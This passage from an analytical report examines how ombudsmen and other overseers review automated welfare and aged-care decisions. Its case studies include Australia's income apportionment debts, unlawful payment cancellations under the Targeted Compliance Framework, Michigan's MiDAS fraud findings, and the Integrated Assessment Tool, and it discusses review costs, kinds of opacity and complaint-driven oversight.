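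Parliament passed the law in 2025. It covers the period from 1 July 1991 to 6 December 2020, according to the Department of Social Services' guide to social security law. Debts from those years are no longer invalid merely because the agency apportioned the income. Officials can also apportion income in new calculations for the same period if they have no better evidence of when people earned it.

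People can apply for a payment on each affected debt from between 20 September 2003 and 6 December 2020. According to Services Australia's *Income Apportionment Resolution Scheme*, the amounts are:

| Size of the debt | Payment |
|---|---|
| Less than $200 | The full debt |
| $200 to $1,999 | $200 |
| $2,000 to $4,999 | $400 |
| $5,000 or more | $600 |

These bands save the agency from recalculating the debt, but they can produce odd results. The Parliamentary Library notes that someone with five debts of $300 would receive $1,000, while someone with a single debt of $15,000 would receive $600. People whose debts were set too low because of apportionment also get a payment. Anyone who accepts a payment gives up the right to sue or seek other compensation over the use of apportionment in that debt. The scheme excludes debts from before September 2003, although apportionment was already unlawful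 then. The Parliamentary Library found no clear reason for the exclusion.

Applications opened on 30 January 2026 and close on 29 January 2027, although the Department of Social Services' *Income Apportionment Resolution Scheme* allows some extensions until January 2028. The department's best guess, which it called highly uncertain, was that 900,000 people with 1.6 million debts between them would apply. By September 2026 Services Australia had started sending out results, but its page about the scheme didn't give the number of applicants, so it is too early to tell whether the scheme is reaching most of the people it was meant for.

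Services Australia's *Information about income apportionment* told people with paused debts to expect letters from June 2026 onwards. They would have four weeks from the date of the letter to arrange repayments.

### Michigan and Britain

How much a review achieves also depends on how many decisions were wrong. If a review corrects a share e of the decisions it examines, each correction costs c / e, ignoring F. At 10 hours a case, each correction takes 20 hours if the review corrects half the decisions, and 100 hours if it corrects a tenth.

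Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS from 2013 to 2015 to accuse benefit claimants of fraud, often without any official looking at the case. The agency later reviewed its fraud findings and concluded that about 85 per cent of some 40,000 findings made by the computer alone were wrong, as were about 44 per cent of some 22,600 in which staff took part.

Britain's problem was closer to Australia's. Carer's Allowance goes to people who look after a disabled person and earn less than a weekly limit. For years, official guidance on averaging irregular earnings didn't match the law, so some carers received demands for money they didn't owe. In late 2025 the government agreed to reassess about 200,000 cases and expected to reduce or cancel the debts of about 26,000 people.

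| Review | Decisions to check | Share corrected in the person's favour | Cases checked per correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, computer alone | About 40,000 | 85% | 1.2 |
| Michigan, with some staff involvement | About 22,600 | 44% | 2.3 |
| Australia, if the government had recalculated every debt | 5.5 million | About 42%, estimated from the sample | 2.4 |
| Britain | About 200,000 | About 13%, forecast | 8 |

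The Australian percentage combines the 63 per cent of debts that used apportionment with the two-thirds of recalculated debts that fell. (It assumes that the debts the agency couldn't recalculate were similar to the others.)

On these figures, Britain has to check more than three times as many cases per correction as Australia would have. But each correction may be worth much more to a British carer. Australian benefits taper off as income rises, so moving some earnings to another fortnight often changes the payment only slightly. A carer who goes over the weekly earnings limit loses that week's whole allowance, so averaging their earnings differently can wipe out months of debt. In Michigan, a correction could clear someone of fraud and cancel the debt and penalties.

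These counts don't include staff hours, so they can't be used to check whether Services Australia's estimate of 7.5 to 30 hours is reasonable. Both other governments were willing to reopen tens or hundreds of thousands of cases, but neither had to deal with anything like 5.5 million.

An ombudsman's investigation costs far less than any of these exercises. Anderson's office heard about income apportionment in February 2023. In August it published its finding that the method was unlawful, and in December it published its second report. The second investigation relied on the agencies' written answers and documents, and the office didn't recalculate any debts. An average cost per complaint, taken from an ombudsman's annual accounts, would be a poor guide to the cost of work like this because it would combine major investigations with complaints that staff settle in a phone call.

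### How far to trust the estimates

Services Australia would have had to do the recalculations, and the department that wrote the analysis was responsible for the policy. Both had reason to prefer a cheaper solution, and so to give a high estimate of the cost of recalculation. Their figures may still be right, but some are worth checking.

The analysis doesn't include the basis for Services Australia's figures of 7.5 and 30 hours, or the number of debts that are simple. If nearly all are simple, the total is close to the bottom of the range, which is a quarter of the top. Most of the debts are small, which suggests many would be fairly simple. But they are also very old, and an employer may have closed or thrown away its payroll records.

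The figure of four hours for each employer's or bank's reply comes from feedback about requests made for tribunal cases, which may not be typical. In the agency's samples, tribunal debts that fell when recalculated covered an average of 480 days, compared with 121 days for ordinary debts. If an ordinary request took two hours instead of four, the $1,422 million would fall by about $445 million.

In the sample, officials recalculated two-thirds of the affected debts from information already on file, without needing to contact employers. The department allowed for this by assuming that only a third of cases would involve outside requests. However, its figure of 7.5 hours for a simple debt covers the whole process, and the analysis doesn't include a separate time for the arithmetic when the evidence is already on file.

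The chosen scheme suggests that finding the affected debts may cost less than the argument against recalculation implies. Services Australia still has to decide whether each debt in an application involved apportionment, and the department expected it to reject 595,325 of the 1.6 million debts because they didn't. The government expected the whole package to cost $286.4 million over its budget forecast period. If that includes the payments, and about a million debts receive around $200 each, roughly $85 million is left for everything else. That is about $53 for each of the 1.6 million debts, or a little over half an hour of staff time at $85.17 an hour.

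This calculation is rough. The scheme's test is also looser than a full review, since Services Australia asks only whether apportionment was "likely" to have affected a debt, not what the correct amount was. But if officials can sort 1.6 million debts this way by the June 2029 deadline, sorting 5.5 million was probably not impossible. Most of the cost of the rejected option must then come from recalculating the debts.

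The list also left out some obvious intermediate options. The department considered recalculating all the affected debts, but not recalculating only the 148,000 still outstanding, where people were about to be asked for more money. At 7.5 to 30 hours each, and $85.17 an hour, that would have cost between about $95 million and $380 million. Since these debts are large, the true cost would probably have been towards the upper end, which is still roughly comparable to the $286.4 million package. Recalculating only these debts would not have helped people who had already repaid, so the government would still have needed some remedy for them. The department also didn't consider waiving only the outstanding debts in full, as Economic Justice Australia, a group of community legal centres, had proposed.

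A high value of c can therefore help an agency by making an outside review of individual cases unaffordable and by strengthening the argument for a law that makes the review unnecessary. The Parliamentary Library's *Bills Digest No. 45, 2025-26* describes income apportionment as the most significant in a series of cases in which Australia has legislated after agencies made unlawful decisions. An agency may benefit from its own poor record-keeping if that is part of why c is high.

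The government argues that recalculation would have done little good even if it had been cheaper. In more than 90 per cent of the recalculated cases the person still owed something, and almost a third would have owed more. Reopening debts that people had repaid decades ago would have caused distress, often over small sums. The department also argued that hiring wouldn't solve the problem, because the work needs experienced staff, who would have to leave current claims waiting. It regarded apportionment as a reasonable method based on real payslips, and pointed out that hardly anyone had objected to it for decades.

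The evidence about small errors is fairly strong, since it comes from the sample and doesn't depend on the disputed hours. The absence of complaints is much weaker evidence. To complain about the problem, a person who received a debt notice would have had to know how the agency had spread the earnings and what the law required, and even officials apparently missed it for about thirty years.

The government could also say that the courts agreed with it about how officials should have calculated debts under the old law. In June 2026 the High Court unanimously accepted the government's reading of "first earned, derived or received", according to *public statement income apportionment following high court decision* (Lye, 2026). That reading didn't make the earlier use of apportionment lawful, which is why the government had needed the 2025 Act.

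The same law waives debts below $250, and includes a one-off waiver for about 1.2 million possible debts that officials hadn't yet assessed. The government's announcement, carried by The Point (2025), said that recovering small accidental debts often costs more than the debts are worth. This reasoning also favours leaving old errors alone, but then the person bears the loss instead of the government.

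Anderson also objected to the department's argument that a full waiver would be unfair to people with other debts. In a submission on the bill, *Social Security and Other Legislation Amendment (Technical Changes No.2) Bill 2025*, Anderson (2025) wrote that it may be fair to treat people differently if the agency broke the law in calculating their debts. The charity Anglicare Australia went further and opposed validation, because it denied people proper consideration of their cases.

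Some cases need individual review whatever the cost. In November 2023 prosecutors told Services Australia that two people convicted in matters involving apportionment were still serving custodial sentences. The government has contacted 159 people whose prosecutions may have relied on apportionment. Prosecutors must prove the material facts beyond reasonable doubt, so an average error from a sample does not help a court determine how much one person received unlawfully. The payment scheme excludes debts for which people were found guilty of fraud. Services Australia will recalculate such a debt for an appeal, but only if the person phones to ask.

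## How transparent systems can still escape review

Australian officials used income apportionment openly for about thirty years. Critics of automated decisions often ask governments to publish the rules, release the code or explain the results. These steps make the decisions less opaque, but they do less to reduce the burden of reviewing them.

### Six kinds of opacity

Whether a system is opaque depends on who is reviewing it. A vendor's program can be opaque to a claimant but not to an ombudsman who has the power to demand documents and the staff to read them.

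Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, list six kinds of opacity. The examples in this table are invented.

| Kind | Cause | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional | Someone conceals the details for commercial reasons | A vendor refuses to release its code |
| Illiterate | The reviewer lacks the technical knowledge to follow the process | An investigator has the code but can't read it |
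| Intrinsic | The machine's reasoning doesn't match human reasoning | A learned model contains thousands of numbers and no stated rule |
| Unwitting | The people running the process don't realise that parts of it matter for accountability | Nobody records why the agency chose a setting |
| Strategic | Someone deliberately presents the information in an inaccessible way | An agency sends 80,000 unsorted pages |
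| Inadvertent | Someone does the same by accident | An agency sends a complete database without explaining its codes |

Only intrinsic opacity requires a learned model. The definition of intentional opacity is a little too narrow for public bodies, which may also withhold details to stop people from gaming a fraud check.

Opacity is the obstacle to review if a complete and clear account of how the system works would let the overseer do the review without extra staff. If the overseer would still have too much work, the obstacle is the review burden.

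### Open or closed, cheap or costly

A system can be both open and easy to review. When an Australian job seeker misses a required task, the government can suspend their benefit and tell them what they must do to get it back. By law, the government can cancel the benefit only if they haven't done this within four weeks of being notified. An investigator can check the timing by subtracting the date of the notice from the date of the cancellation, and a computer could do the same for every case.

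Income apportionment was open but costly to review, because officials had to open each file to find out whether a debt involved it.

A closed system can be cheap to review if an outsider can work out the right answer without it. One possible example is the rental subsidy program that stayed closed after a freedom of information request. If the law sets the subsidy formula, and the tenant has their own rent and income figures, anyone can use them to calculate the correct amount and compare it with the payment.

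Britain's Home Office uses a tool to help decide which planned marriages and civil partnerships to investigate as possible shams. The tool is closed, and reviewing it takes a lot of work. According to Legal Action Group, the legal charity Public Law Project used freedom of information requests from 2020 to 2022 to find out how it worked. One reply took nearly eight months. The Home Office refused to disclose most of the tool's eight criteria, but the charity discovered that it used machine learning and that possible bias in its training data was a continuing concern.

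In early 2023 the charity wrote to the Home Office ahead of possible legal action. It learned that the tool now used six criteria, and that since at least the end of 2021 an official had reviewed every case the tool flagged before any investigation. Some of the information the charity had obtained earlier was therefore out of date. An ombudsman could presumably have obtained the documents sooner, but would still have had to work out which version of the tool assessed each couple.

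### A published formula and ten million decisions

Imagine a winter fuel grant with a formula that fits on one page. The grant is $400, less 10 cents for every dollar of monthly income above $2,000. The government publishes both the formula and the code. Software makes ten million decisions a year using income figures from a tax database, and deletes those figures after thirty days. (This isn't a silly policy, since keeping records of everything raises privacy concerns, as Cobbe and colleagues point out.)

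Suppose an agency makes ten million automated decisions a year and deletes the income figure used in each one after thirty days. If an investigator needs fifteen minutes to compare one figure with the applicant's payslips, a team of ten, with 15,000 working hours a year, can check 60,000 decisions, or 0.6 per cent of the total, provided it reaches each one in time. If 1 per cent of the decisions are wrong, 100,000 people received the wrong amount, and a random check will find about 600 of them. The team will have a very good estimate of the error rate, but by the end of the year the agency will have deleted most of the figures that could have helped to identify the other 99,400.

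Now suppose the government keeps the formula secret but stores every income figure. An ombudsman can demand the formula and recalculate all ten million grants by computer, which would expose any mistake in the code. Complete records are more useful than a published formula to an overseer with strong legal powers, although a claimant might prefer the formula.

The recalculation still wouldn't show whether the income figures were right. A computer could compare them with a second database, but if both databases got the same wrong figures from an employer, they would match. Someone eventually has to check the figures against payslips.

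### The argument in steps

The case against relying on openness alone can be set out as four premises and a conclusion:

1. Published rules do not show whether they fitted a person's facts.
2. Checking that takes human time.
3. Automation raises the number of decisions but not the number of reviewers.
4. Many errors are small or fall on people who seldom complain, so nobody brings them to an overseer's attention.
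5. Openness alone therefore does not secure oversight.

Someone can accept this conclusion and still think that governments should publish their rules, or that oversight is impossible unless they do.

Reviewing a decision about a single payment can be slow. *An Australian’s Struggle for Support in a System Primed to Punish* (O'Donovan, 2026) describes a man whose unemployment payment the agency cancelled in July 2025, two days after granting it. He had not entered into a job plan within 28 days of an interview, and the agency cancelled the payment for that reason. A tribunal decided the case on 16 July 2026, almost a year later. Most of that time was probably spent waiting, but delay is also part of the review burden.

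The number of decisions can also be very large. *Centrelink threatening payment suspensions at rate of five a minute* (Kelly, 2025) reports an advocacy group's estimate, based on government data, that Australians on unemployment and disability payments receive more than five suspension notices a minute. Spending ten minutes reviewing each notice would require roughly 300 full-time staff.

The argument also seems to assume that reviewers find errors by checking decisions one at a time. The main question raised by Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework is whether they have to.

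### The word that changed in 2022

The Targeted Compliance Framework began in July 2018. It penalises job seekers who repeatedly miss required tasks, such as job searches and appointments. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) is responsible for the policy, and Services Australia decides on the financial penalties. Contracted employment providers set most people's tasks and record when they miss them.

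According to DEWR's *Payment cancellation decisions for persistent mutual obligation failures*, a person usually risked having their payment cancelled the eighth time they missed a task without a reasonable excuse. If it was cancelled, they had to apply again and go without the payment for four weeks, losing at least $1,430 at 2025 rates.

The decision to cancel a payment was partly automated. A Services Australia official first considered whether the person had a reasonable excuse. If the official found none, they recorded a failure and the software immediately cancelled the payment.

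Until 8 April 2022 this process matched the law, under which the payment "must" be cancelled in these circumstances. An amendment then changed "must" to "may", so officials had to consider whether cancellation was appropriate, even if the person had no reasonable excuse. The government's explanatory notes gave the example of someone who misses a morning appointment but turns up later that day.

The agencies didn't change the software or the procedures, so officials kept recording failures and the software kept cancelling payments without anyone considering the new question. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found that these cancellations were unlawful. DEWR counted 985 of them, affecting 964 people, between 8 April 2022 and 4 July 2024.

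The framework was only partly transparent. Anyone could read the new wording in the Act, and the government stated in the explanatory notes that it didn't intend to change existing processes. A careful reader could have wondered how a new discretion would work without a new step in the process. But the public documents didn't make clear that recording a failure triggered an automatic cancellation, and even DEWR's lawyers seem not to have understood this.

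DEWR's policy staff thought the lawyers knew how the automation worked, and the lawyers thought the policy staff understood what the amendment meant. The department later told the ombudsman that the amendment was never designed to support automated decisions.

Services Australia nearly caught the problem. In April 2021, while DEWR was drafting the bill, Services Australia asked what removing "must" would mean and said it was "critically important" to meet. The agencies met four days later. DEWR then repeated by email that the bill was intended to support existing processes, and Services Australia raised no further concerns. It couldn't give the ombudsman any record of how it had reached that view. This looks like unwitting opacity, since staff apparently didn't realise that anyone would later need to know.

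The same 2022 Act required DEWR's secretary to set up a Digital Protections Framework covering transparency, natural justice and other safeguards. More than three years later, the ombudsman found that this still hadn't happened. DEWR consulted the public on a draft in September 2026.

### Why the quality checks missed it

Both agencies had many checks. DEWR reviewed demerits and the records of people approaching the penalty stage, trained decision-makers, and tested the software before each release. The tests checked the system against the department's business rules, but the Commonwealth Ombudsman could not be sure that they also checked it against the law.

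Services Australia had a team that investigated serious harm to customers, and a quality-checking system to test whether decisions had support in legislation. The ombudsman thought the quality checks would probably have missed the problem, because the agency assumed that the automatic cancellations were lawful. A checker working on that assumption would have had no reason to mark a cancellation as an error.

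A replay wouldn't have helped either, since it would only have repeated the cancellations.

The department was better at finding coding errors, although it could be very slow to fix them. In April 2020 its IT staff discovered that since 2018 the system had been keeping people in the penalty stage for too long. They found a second error of this kind in June 2021. Together they affected 1,165 people, but DEWR didn't release fixes until August and September 2023. Those fixes created a third error, which led to 99 incorrect penalties for 73 people. Casey's *Another big little Targeted Compliance Framework crisis* says departmental records show 55 IT defects in all.

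### From the alarm to the pause

Outside lawyers advising DEWR on a different issue raised the problem. By then the cancellations had been unlawful for about seventeen months.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 April 2022 | "Must" becomes "may" |
| September 2023 | The outside lawyers raise the problem |
| Almost six weeks later | DEWR formally asks for initial advice |
| March 2024 | DEWR receives draft advice |
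| 4 July 2024 | DEWR's secretary pauses the cancellations, with no public announcement |
| September 2024 | The lawyers finalise their advice |
| 27 November 2024 | DEWR staff brief the ombudsman's office |
| 28 November 2024 | DEWR mentions the problem in a public data release |
| 6 August 2025 | The ombudsman publishes the first report |

DEWR took almost ten months after the lawyers' warning to pause the cancellations. If the 985 cancellations were spread evenly over time, about 350 happened during those months.

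The ombudsman thought it was unclear whether DEWR should have stopped in September 2023, when it knew only that there was a risk. But the ombudsman thought DEWR knew enough to act well before July once it had the draft advice in March 2024. The ombudsman concluded that DEWR appeared to have passed the risk to job seekers by carrying on, and that it should have contacted the ombudsman's office around the time of the pause, nearly five months before it did.

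The cancellations for repeated failures are still on hold. DEWR resumed two other parts of the framework on 26 October 2026 and expects to bring back the rest in early 2027.

### One legal check would have exposed every case

A lawyer who knew how the software worked could have found the fault by reading one section of the Act, without opening any job seeker's file. In the previous section's cost model, finding the fault required only F, the cost of understanding the system. A reviewer could also have found it from a single file by asking who had decided that cancellation was appropriate. Nobody had decided this for any of the 985 cancellations.

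This is a serious objection to the idea that reviewers must examine many decisions to find errors. The cancellations were also few enough to review, at only about 36 a month. Ten investigators could have reviewed all 985 in about eight months, spending 10 hours per case.

Even a cheap check may not happen if nobody is responsible for doing it. The four-week rule for suspended payments should have been easy to check, but DEWR did not identify an error in its application until September 2024. According to DEWR's *Compensation for cancellation of income support payments under the Targeted Compliance Framework*, an IT problem had generally caused cancellations under the rule to happen about two days too early since December 2020, because the software counted 28 days from the wrong notice. Economic Justice Australia estimates that about 310,000 people had payments unlawfully cancelled between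 2020 and 2024 (The Point, 2026).

The legal check also took little work only for someone who already understood the software, and understanding it for the whole framework was a major project. Deloitte reviewed the computer system for DEWR and reported in June 2025 that it could give no assurance about the integrity of the system's decisions. According to Garbutt-Young's *System that cancelled welfare payments taken offline*, the government later took the system offline for several months for a major upgrade.

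The lawyers found the fault through one legal insight, but DEWR then had to work out what should have happened to each person. It reviewed all 985 cancellations, using its own records and those of Services Australia and the employment providers. If the records had too little detail, or seemed to justify the cancellation, DEWR asked the person for more information. They might have been ill, without transport or experiencing family violence when they missed the appointment. The software could cancel a payment without this information, and by the time DEWR asked for it, some of the events were three years old.

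### Decisions by officials were no cheaper to review

Overseers never had enough staff to check every decision that officials made by hand. Reviewing one automated decision may take less work than reviewing one made by an official, because software can log every step and apply the same rule each time, while an official might leave only a tick on a form. In the Revenue NSW investigations, the hardest thing to establish was what the officials had been thinking.

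Officials were also part of the problem in the Targeted Compliance Framework. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that they didn't consider whether cancelling a payment was appropriate. If the agencies had removed the software and left their procedures unchanged, officials might well have cancelled the same payments by hand.

So automation doesn't necessarily make a single decision more expensive to review. It more clearly increases the number of decisions, at least for Revenue NSW's garnishee orders. It also makes errors more uniform. If officials had each read the amended Act and decided for themselves, some would probably have noticed the word "may" and let people keep their payments. Fewer people would have been harmed, but a reviewer would have found it harder to tell which of the remaining cancellations were unlawful.

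### Publication lets outside groups help

People other than ombudsmen and auditors can also review a system. The day after DEWR disclosed the problem in its data release, the head of ACOSS, Australia's peak body for community services, wrote to the minister urging the government to refer itself to the federal ombudsman. Other groups produced the estimates of early cancellations and of suspension notices. In October 2026 several of them objected to the return of some cancellation powers, pointing out that more than 80,000 payments had been cancelled under these rules in the year before the pause (Antipoverty Centre, *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations*, 2026).

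This work is valuable and costs the overseer very little. It weakens the premise that the number of reviewers stays the same as decisions increase.

But the amended Act had been public since 2022, and the ombudsman's account gives no sign that an outside group spotted the mismatch before the lawyers did. Advocacy groups had warned for years that automating these decisions was risky, but they could not point to this fault. They could do much more once DEWR had published counts of its decisions and admitted that something was wrong. That suggests governments should publish known errors and outcome data as well as rules. Even then, outsiders can't normally see a claimant's file, and they may wait a long time for anything a government doesn't want to release, as Public Law Project did with the Home Office.

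### Burden may itself be a form of opacity

If an ombudsman lacks the resources to find out what happened, the system is in practice closed to them. Some of the six kinds of opacity already depend on resources. An office can overcome illiterate opacity by hiring a programmer, and with enough staff it can read the 80,000 unsorted pages.

A critic could also say that the imaginary fuel grant was never transparent, because the government published the formula but destroyed its record of the facts behind each decision. This seems right, since publishing the rules doesn't make individual decisions open. The thought experiment therefore counts only against people who think publishing the rules is enough.

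A system can be transparent and still be too burdensome to review. If the government kept every income figure and gave the ombudsman full access, the ombudsman would know exactly how the software calculated each grant but still couldn't check ten million incomes against payslips. Calling this burden opacity would suggest that more disclosure is the answer, when the office needs more staff or a way to check that takes less work.

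A lack of transparency and the cost of review overlap most when evidence is missing. The loss adds to the cost of the review if another body has a copy, but if no copy exists, hiring more staff or promising openness won't recover the evidence.

### Which premises survive

Published rules still don't show whether they fitted a person's facts. A published law also doesn't show whether the software follows it, as the Targeted Compliance Framework illustrates.

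The premise about human time is too broad. Comparing a rule with the law takes expert time, but mostly just once per rule. Reviewers have to work case by case when they check the facts about each person or make a judgment that nobody made when the case was decided.

The volume of decisions is a convincing explanation for why suspension notices escaped review, but it doesn't explain why 36 cancellations a month did too. Review capacity can also grow, since parliaments can fund more reviewers and outside groups can do some of the work.

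People who lost four weeks' income had a strong reason to complain, but many of them may have found it hard to do so. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found that 46 per cent of those affected were First Nations people, compared with an average of 16 per cent of people using the employment service, and that 24 per cent had a recorded vulnerability such as mental illness or homelessness. Even a confident complainant would probably have argued only about their excuse, because they had no reason to know that an official should also have considered a second question. It is therefore plausible that few people complained, although this isn't direct evidence of how many did.

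Someone has to be responsible for comparing the working system with the current law. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's guidance already tells agencies to test automated systems against legislation whenever they modify them, and to keep monitoring them afterwards. Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) tested its software before new releases. But when the law changed in April 2022, the software stayed the same, so there was no new release to trigger a test.

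## Complaints, self-started investigations and the overseer's resources

An ombudsman could have compared Australia's cancellation software with the amended Act at any time after April 2022. Without a complaint, the office would have had to pick this system out of all those the federal government runs. Waiting for a complaint costs less but depends on people knowing that something has gone wrong.

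### Fire alarms and police patrols

The American political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz named these two approaches in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984). In "police patrol" oversight, Congress examines a sample of what agencies do, on its own initiative, to catch and deter violations. In "fire alarm" oversight, Congress sets up procedures that let citizens and interest groups check agencies' decisions, and steps in when one of these groups or citizens protests.

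Other scholars had accused Congress of neglecting oversight. McCubbins and Schwartz replied that its members sensibly preferred responding to complaints ("fire alarms") to searching for violations themselves ("police patrols"). On patrol, they would spend much of their time on decisions that harmed nobody, and would still miss most violations because they would see only a sample. With alarms, the public does most of the searching and bears most of the cost, and politicians get the credit for helping people with a grievance. One objection is that alarms serve individuals and organised groups better than the public at large. McCubbins and Schwartz thought whether this was a fault depended on one's politics.

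Their theory is about legislators who want to be re-elected. An ombudsman doesn't need votes and is itself one of the alarms that a parliament has installed, but the argument about costs still applies. When an office waits for complaints, claimants have to notice the error, find their letters and explain what happened. When it patrols, its own staff have to look for errors.

### What automation changes

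People seldom complain about something they can't see, such as the software that chose Revenue NSW's debtors.

On the other hand, an automated error may affect so many people that somebody is bound to complain. Suppose the same fault harms m people, and each has an independent chance p of complaining. The chance of at least one complaint is:

1 − (1 − p)^m

If one in a thousand people harmed by an error complains, an error that harms one person has a 0.1 per cent chance of reaching the ombudsman. The chance rises to 63 per cent for an error that harms 1,000 people and 99 per cent for one that harms 5,000.

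The weak point is the assumption that complaints are independent. People affected by the same error can also share a reason not to complain. If the agency never tells anyone that software cancelled their payment, p may be close to zero for all 5,000 people at once.

Somebody at the ombudsman's office must also recognise that a complaint may come from an error affecting many people. On these figures, an error that harms 5,000 people would produce about five complaints. Five different officers might handle them, and each might get one person's payment restored and close the file.

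Automation also lets a patrol achieve much more than it could when officials decided each case separately, because one check of a rule covers every decision made with it. But there are many systems to check. If each of the 275 systems on the New South Wales list took 3,000 hours to understand, as in the invented example, the total would be 825,000 hours, or 55 years' work for the example's ten investigators.

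They could instead spend 40 hours on each system, only comparing its rules with the current law, and finish in about nine months. This check would miss a lot, and might well have missed the fault in the cancellation software.

### How many complaints become investigations

The NSW Ombudsman received 8,492 complaints it could act on in the second half of 2025 and finalised four maladministration investigations. In the first half of 2026 it handled 8,913 such complaints and finalised six investigations, according to the International Ombudsman Institute's *Casebook July 2026* (2026). Over the year, it finalised about one investigation for every 1,700 of these complaints.

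Staff can settle many complaints without an investigation, by phoning or writing to the agency, and one investigation may cover hundreds of complaints. But with only ten investigations to cover everything it oversees, the office has few chances to examine an automated system in depth. One of those finalised in 2026 was about the disposal of an elderly tenant's belongings after sewage leaks.

### How an own-initiative investigation works

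According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Work Practice Manual*, the federal office has two teams that specialise in these investigations, each led by a director. An investigation can start from a trend in complaints, a news story or an agency's own admission, and the manual notes that "sometimes even a single complaint can indicate a systemic issue". A separate team watches for such patterns across the office. The investigators then list possible topics in an options paper, with a rough estimate of how long each would take, and the ombudsman chooses one.

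The investigators can make preliminary inquiries before they formally open an investigation. Once it is open, they send the agency written questions and may meet with officials to go through them, because this tends to get better answers. They may follow up with site visits, interviews and further rounds of questions.

Interviews can reveal what officials actually do, which the agency's written procedures may not. They also take up staff time. The manual recommends that a second person attend to take notes, even though it describes a voice recorder as crucial. If junior officials might hold back in front of their managers, the investigators can tell the agency to keep the managers out.

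The ombudsman must approve the draft report before the agency sees it. The agency may then correct errors of fact and state whether it accepts each recommendation. Some agencies have also tried to edit the text, which the office doesn't allow. After the ombudsman approves the final version, the same teams ask the agency for evidence that it has done what it agreed to do, so every investigation adds to their work in later years.

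An own-initiative investigation often starts after someone else has noticed a problem, rather than from the ombudsman's own routine checks. The federal ombudsman opened one into Robodebt in 2017 as complaints and press attention grew, according to InnovationAus' *Ombudsman armed with new powers to avoid Robodebt repeat*. The agencies told the ombudsman's office about income apportionment and the unlawful benefit cancellations, and ACOSS (2025) says it lodged a complaint about possibly illegal cancellations in December 2024.

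The power to start an investigation without a complaint is still valuable because it lets an office look beyond one person's case to everyone's. England's ombudsman for local councils generally needs a complaint before it can investigate. Its newsletter, *News from the Ombudsman* (2026), discusses a review of the public sector ombudsman system. According to the blog avoncliffmills, the review covers what powers ombudsmen need to investigate systemic failings and whether their recommendations should be binding.

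### The aged-care assessment tool

Australia's health department uses software called the Integrated Assessment Tool to help decide what support older people receive. An assessor interviews the person at home and enters the answers. A "rules-based algorithm" then places the person in a funding level, according to the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system*. For home support, a separate algorithm sets the person's priority.

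The assessor can't overrule the algorithm's result. The government decided this in the 2024–25 budget process, according to The Nightly's *Health officials reveal no audit on algorithm which assesses older Aussies*, and officials later told a Senate hearing that they hadn't consulted anyone on the final algorithm.

HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026) reports hundreds of complaints from families, assessors and advocacy groups about the aged care tool after its rollout in November 2025. By late March 2026 there had been about 800 requests for review, according to Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care*. These figures probably understate the number of unhappy people, since HelloCare found families who were afraid to ask for a review in case the person they cared for ended up with less.

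People could see this decision and compare it with their own needs. An assessor had visited them at home and, in some cases, disagreed with the outcome. Many automated decisions involve no one who has met the person and could question the result.

The federal ombudsman announced an investigation in mid-April 2026, as the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) confirms. HelloCare reported that the office was then looking into complaints about the tool, not the tool itself. *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (2026), by the motor neurone disease charity MND Australia, argued that an inquiry limited to complaints might miss the central issue.

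The report came out on 26 October 2026, about six months later, and did examine the tool. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) gives these findings:

- The department had administered the assessment system unreasonably.
- The law gave assessors no authority to replace the software's decision, even if they thought the result was clinically inappropriate.
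- Public information didn't adequately explain how the answers produced the result, and without more transparency the tool was a "technological black box".
- The department hadn't complied with two recommendations of the Robodebt royal commission. One was for plain-language explanations, a route to review, and publication of business rules and algorithms. The other was for a body to monitor and audit automated decisions.

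(The last finding seems a little hard on the department, which could hardly have set up a monitoring body for the whole government.)

The department defended the tool by pointing out that it had run 22,000 live trials of the questions in 2023 and had used more than 200,000 assessments completed in 2024–25 to improve the funding algorithm. The ombudsman answered that the trials and consultations involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. Even a large trial under those conditions is weak evidence about the current tool and legislation.

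The investigation didn't test whether the results were clinically correct or establish how often they were wrong. An ombudsman can check in the Act whether an assessor may override the software, but checking whether the software underestimated someone's needs requires assessing that person again. Two experts may disagree, so there may be no agreed right answer to compare the software with. Open Forum's *Australia’s aged care algorithm comes under fire* points out that the tool combines eleven tests, each with its own error rate, and that no studies show how well the combined assessment predicts the services people go on to use.

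The report makes a strong case that the system needs a human override, but it doesn't indicate how many people would benefit from one.

The ombudsman recommended a law allowing officials to substitute their own decision when the result was clinically inappropriate or against the older person's interests. The department "noted" this recommendation rather than accepting it, and cited a narrower process for complex cases. The government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027. It also announced an independent review of both algorithms, with a report due in the first half of that year.

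The department made some changes before the report came out. On 6 October it published information about the funding algorithm, although the ombudsman said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use this information to reproduce results. The department also let assessors edit assessments afterwards. An expert quoted in The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* criticised this as inefficient and said it avoided the deeper questions about the tool.

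It is hard to tell how much of this was due to the ombudsman, because the department was also under pressure from others. In July 2026 the Senate passed a bill to restore the human override, according to *Greens Call on Labor to scrap broken aged care assessment tool* (Australian Greens, 2026), a press release from one of the bill's sponsors. A bill must also pass the lower house to become law. In November a Senate committee called for immediate changes to the legislation (Yesil, 2026, *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul*).

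### Complaints written with AI

A chatbot can turn a vague grievance into a formal complaint in a few seconds. This makes it easier for people to complain, but someone still has to read each complaint.

Investigators at New Zealand's Office of the Ombudsman are seeing more complaints that appear to come from AI, according to *Ombudsman's office releases new guidance on official information and the use of AI* (October 2026). Chief Ombudsman John Allen said some lack focus and take a long time to progress. They can dwell on trivial details or add things that aren't true. Allen also acknowledged that AI can help people who struggle to put their concerns into words.

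Ministers and agencies told the office that people are also using AI to write many more requests for official information. Central government agencies, excluding the police and defence, completed over 87,000 requests in the last financial year. If AI leads people to make broader requests, agencies will refuse or delay more of them, and some of those requesters will presumably complain to the ombudsman.

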